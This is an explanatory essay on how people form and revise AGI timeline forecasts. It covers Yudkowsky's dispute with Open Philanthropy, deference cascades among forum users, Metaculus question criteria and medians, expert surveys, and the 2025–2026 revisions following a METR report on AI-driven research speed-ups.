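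Another commenter estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. The commenter cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky said that his belief in a better than 10% chance of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly he planned to prioritise the cause. Because Karnofsky wrote this at the time, it is better evidence than anyone's memory of their motives. An itemised list of grants would be stronger evidence, but nobody in the thread produced one.

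Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He replied that when funders tell researchers they think AI is far off and probably won't kill everyone, but will pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. The commenter asked whether this meant the facts about funding didn't matter to Yudkowsky's charge. His reply does seem to make a different charge. A foundation could spend most of its money on early scenarios and still choose bad projects, but then its late median date wouldn't have determined where the money went.

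Open Philanthropy's report on how quickly AI might speed up its own development is a good test of the claim about social approval. It pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT, when such views had become safer to hold. Someone who worked on it says that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT. If so, the foundation's staff had reached and written up their conclusion before it became respectable, although they hadn't published it.

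Oxford has a stronger defence. The eight medians in Ord's 2017 exercise centred on 2034, only 17 years ahead. The participants answered separately, so they weren't adjusting their answers to fit in on the day, though colleagues may well have influenced one another beforehand. In Yudkowsky's thread, Ord concludes that the charge against Oxford is wrong. His records don't show that it is wrong about Open Philanthropy, which had the money. MacAskill adds that people close to the foundation generally seemed to him to expect AI earlier than Cotra's report forecast, but that is an impression from memory.

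The claim about approval also became harder to test as the argument went on. Yudkowsky cited superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, as an example of grantees telling a funder what it wants to hear. He said they had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter pointed out that the published results implied at least 5%, and that the superforecasters had been much more sceptical about AI than the foundation was, the opposite of what one would expect if they had wanted to please it. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025.

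Yudkowsky suggested that the foundation might have secretly wanted critics even more cautious than itself. The commenter answered that people could tell a plausible story like this for almost any result. Yudkowsky partly conceded, accepting that the superforecasters may have been honest and bad at forecasting AI. Alexander had made the same objection to Taylor six years earlier, when the supposed bias was towards early dates.

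### Refusing to name a year

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calls naming particular years a "cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than the intuitions behind them, and that he would then rely on the words. He also found that thinking about AGI dates was bad for his mental health, and worried that other people would cope less well.

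Yudkowsky had a reason to expect the numbers to be bad. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. A date for AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec got the first of these right, but Yudkowsky argues that not knowing either of the others was enough to make his date wrong. Yudkowsky had also gotten a date wrong himself, having worn a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" to a science fiction convention as a young man.

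Moravec's mistake shows that a careful date can be badly wrong, but not that giving a date makes you think worse. Kokotajlo's experience suggests that working one out can improve your thinking. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each assumption to the value he found most plausible, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo didn't admit that his intuition came first and the assumptions afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that people do often fit models to their intuitions, but that playing with the model had changed his.

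Kokotajlo benefited from examining the assumptions, but a listener who hears only "2030" doesn't get that benefit. Benson-Tilsen made a related point about his own numbers, which combined things he had thought hard about with things he knew nothing about, such as how many people would be doing original AI research in 15 years. Someone given a single probability couldn't tell these apart.

Yudkowsky has refused to name a year, but other people have attributed one to him. He conceded in the 2021 dialogue that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". A commenter in his thread put it at 2028–2030, based on the bet with Caplan and a December 2022 tweet saying that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The commenter admits that both were partly jokes. The bet's terms make it poor evidence for any particular date. The tweet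 was meant to dampen hype about ChatGPT, and "a fair chance" needn't mean 50%.

Someone else estimated 2029 by also using a few more remarks and Yudkowsky's bets on a prediction market, where he had bet on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at prices of up to 40%. But if 40% was his real probability, he thought humanity was more likely than not to survive past 2030. His median for AGI itself could still have been 2029, or several years earlier or later.

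The first commenter also drew conclusions from which forecasts Yudkowsky attacks. He had argued at length against a median of 2050 and said little against very early dates, so readers reasonably assumed that he expected AGI early. Yudkowsky says he told Cotra that neither of them knew. He says his only reason for adding that her timelines were too long was that she could fairly ask in which direction he thought she was wrong. Another commenter thought he could have said only that, if AGI does come late, it won't be for the reasons in her report. That would have criticised her argument without revealing a date, but it would also have given people no forecast to score later.

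## What surveys, Metaculus and changes of mind show

People who defend stated dates and people who call them badges disagree partly about facts: whether people reach their dates independently, whether public forecasts provide a standard for judging private dates, and whether people change their dates because of new evidence or because their friends changed theirs.

### Ten people's dates

By October 2022 it was fashionable on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready. Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people had worked out their dates themselves. If so, they were treating one another's dates as separate evidence when the dates all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would be an information cascade, in which people copy a view and then count the copies as support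 for it.

Clarke feared that people would become too sure of their dates, and that those who talked to each other most would converge on similar dates for no good reason. People who don't say whose views they are following never have to check whether they chose those people sensibly.

Suppose you ask ten acquaintances when they expect AGI. Seven say 2030 and three say 2045, so the average is 2034.5 and the median is 2030. But if the seven all took 2030 from one report, and the three each reached 2045 separately, you have only four independent estimates, with an average of about 2041 and a median of 2045. The report may still deserve more weight than each of the other estimates if it took a year of work and they took an afternoon. If the seven checked the report before accepting it, their agreement is also some evidence for 2030. You can't make any of these adjustments if you only know the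 ten dates.

As a remedy, Clarke suggested that people name their sources and ask others how they got their dates. Someone might say they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework, thought for half an hour and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Another person might say they simply trust Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most.

Giving reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. One commenter pointed out that a person who hears "AI is N years away" with a technical argument attached may think the argument persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. Another remembered asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon, and they said that smart people they trusted expected it. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head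 of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so the belief they had copied was true, but they had much less evidence for it than their number suggested.

At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke also ran a survey asking people to rank the three people they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves (meaning their independent impressions), each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the safety researcher Paul Christiano came next, well ahead of everyone else. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because the three relied on similar assumptions.

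The respondents were volunteers and may not have been typical even of the two forums. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one, and they may have disagreed about how much checking turns deference into an independent impression. One commenter suspected that some respondents claimed a view of their own because it is "cool" to have one, and thought that some of the less popular sources were themselves deferring to the popular ones. Both problems would make the survey understate how much people deferred.

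Copying can make dates later as well as earlier. Kokotajlo once asked readers of one of his posts for their independent impressions and for their views after taking other people's opinions into account. The independent impressions were notably earlier, which suggests that deference had lengthened these readers' dates. He called this weak evidence, and his readers were not a random sample. He also pointed out that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it, so anyone who copied publicly stated dates was missing many of the early ones.

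### Metaculus and its fine print

People who don't want to rely on their friends can look up public forecasts. They most often quote those from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Each question there has written criteria for when it counts as answered, and the criteria for its two well-known AGI questions are very different.

The easier milestone is in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to do four things that a typical college graduate would find easy:

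- pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
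- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A system that passed could still be far from able to do most people's jobs. An AI could also fail because its developers had trained it on too many old SAT papers, even if it had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires much more. According to the Longterm Wiki, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch it out, do well on benchmarks of academic knowledge and programming, and assemble a model Ferrari. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 could sensibly answer 2031 if they think robots will take longer to be able to assemble the car.

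The medians have moved a long way in both directions:

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
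| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The table leaves out some of the swings. The "weakly general" median had already fallen to 2032 in August 2020 before rising back to 2047 by October 2021. The latest medians predate the November 2026 revisions and have wide ranges. For "general" AI, forecasters put the middle half of their probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

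A third Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will follow. In mid-2026 the median was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence at about January 2030, ten months before the median for "general" AI. Only 357 people had answered the third question, against about 1,900 for "general" AI, and some of them may expect a superintelligence that can't build a model car, which the "general" AI question requires. It's more likely that few forecasters had compared their answers across the questions.

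It is doubtful that these forecasts keep anyone's private date in check. Metaculus did not rank near the top in Clarke's survey. Its forecasters may also wait years to learn their scores on the AGI questions, and an early tally of its AI questions was discouraging. The tally used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A year before the questions resolved, the community's forecasts averaged 0.254. Metaculus's own weighted forecast did much better, at 0.107, but there were only 13 questions.

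Forecasts about the following year are quicker to check, though they may not show whose AGI date is better. Epoch AI compared how well people had predicted AI progress in 2025 with when they expected human-level AI. Those who expected it after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch's explanation is that people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. It gives Erdil and *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland as an example. Both could be right about next year's scores and still have AGI dates many years apart.

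### Asking more people

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform humans. The median answer was 23 years for every task and 92 years for every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should take 69 years longer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the medians were 2047 and 2116, down from 2060 and 2164 in a survey a year earlier.

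One LessWrong reader concluded that the typical respondent hadn't thought about the question properly. Another replied that researchers may know a lot about what current AI lacks and still be bad at turning that knowledge into a date. On this reading, a researcher who answers "five years" thinks only engineering remains, while one who answers anything from 20 to 93 years thinks major pieces are missing and nobody knows how to start on them. The answer would then be useful for learning how much work the researcher thinks is left, but not for predicting when AGI will arrive.

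A newer panel also gives late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts for AGI. It uses a demanding definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, among other things, beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts were also forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. The panel also shows that people outside the AI safety world change their minds too. When it began, superforecasters most often expected AI to be the technology of the decade (38%). By the eighth round, their most common choice was technology of the century (43%).

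Wording can have an enormous effect on the results of surveys like these. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the survey used percentages, and 750,000 times lower when it used odds of one in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

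Forum readers expect AGI much sooner. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the median answer for when AI will be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now was 2035 on the Effective Altruism Forum and 2030 on LessWrong. For the singularity, the LessWrong median was later, at 2040 compared with 2038.5 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents had to choose from 21 fixed answers, with none between 2032 and 2035.

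The groups do have different typical dates, as you would expect if stating a date signaled group membership. But people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to spend time on LessWrong, and some of the gap comes from asking about different milestones. The polls can't separate these explanations because each person answered only once. Tracking how the same people change their minds is more useful.

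### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Many people's dates moved twice in 2025. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode by Rob Wiblin, forecasts moved much earlier after OpenAI released its reasoning models o1 and o3, then moved back later as the models' limitations became clear.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave reasons that others could check for revising his timeline that August. He had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If they had been right, the best models might by August have completed, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete half the time, called their "time horizon". It had grown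 more slowly than those arguments suggested, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps that would have supported the earliest dates.

Greenblatt had said what fast progress would look like, so the evidence could count against it. His exact medians were less firm. In a later discussion he compared them with those of two other forecasters, corrected himself after checking his numbers, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

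Others saw the year's postponements as excuses. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a late-2025 post by a critic of early dates, compares them to Elon Musk's yearly promises that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within a year. The critic complained that *AI 2027* had become "AI 2029" and that the Metaculus date had slipped from 2030 to 2033. In a footnote, the critic calculated that if the Metaculus date kept slipping by three years every year, it would reach 2057 by 2033, but admitted that this was a ridiculous way to forecast. The critic accepted that postponing a date can be reasonable, but thought that people who do so repeatedly should reconsider their basic assumptions.

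The dates then moved the other way. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had promised to revise its dates in both directions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates were slightly earlier again by August. Their original method extrapolated METR's time horizons, but they acknowledged that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They therefore added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

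This record doesn't look like Musk's, because a group that only made excuses would have had no reason to move its dates earlier. It also shows how unsettled the method was, even among professional AGI forecasters.

### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the evaluators at METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

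Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With such a system, a company would do better relying on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was the METR report, from which the group calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

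If you gave something less than a 4% chance and then come to believe it has happened, you should change your mind a lot, so the group's move was consistent with what it had written down beforehand. But the result also counted against the model, and the group couldn't say with any confidence what was wrong with it. Most of the group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the old model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

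On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), in which he expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He cited METR's report but said his views had been changing for three months, which would mean they started to change before it came out. His main argument was about mathematics, where AI had gone in about two years from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar reward. He argued that AI research should suit AI even better than mathematics does, because companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't much care about understanding for its own sake.

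Christiano publicly revised his forecast in the same month. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

Mowshowitz thought the revisions were in the right direction but complained that many seemed to be people "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. If he is right, the date when some people announced a revision is a poor guide to when the evidence appeared. He also worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

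So many revisions in two weeks could mean that people had read the same report or copied one another, and there are signs of both. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping to research and write his essay, and he interviewed Christiano the same month. Kokotajlo and Christiano were among the people Clarke's respondents had named most often four years earlier. But Patel's argument from mathematics didn't depend on the AI Futures Project's model, and Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

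METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. People who changed their dates because of METR's report were therefore partly deferring to METR, since they could examine its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

The timing of a changed forecast can't show whether someone responded to evidence or copied another person, as a made-up case illustrates. Ana gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and Ben gives it 50%. They both read a report that they consider four times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Ana's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Now suppose Ana never reads the report, but hears Ben say 80% and settles halfway between his number and her old one. She arrives at the same 50% in the same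 week. If the report were later withdrawn, Ana would go back to 20% if she had read it, but if she had copied Ben, she would stay at 50% until he told her he had changed his mind.
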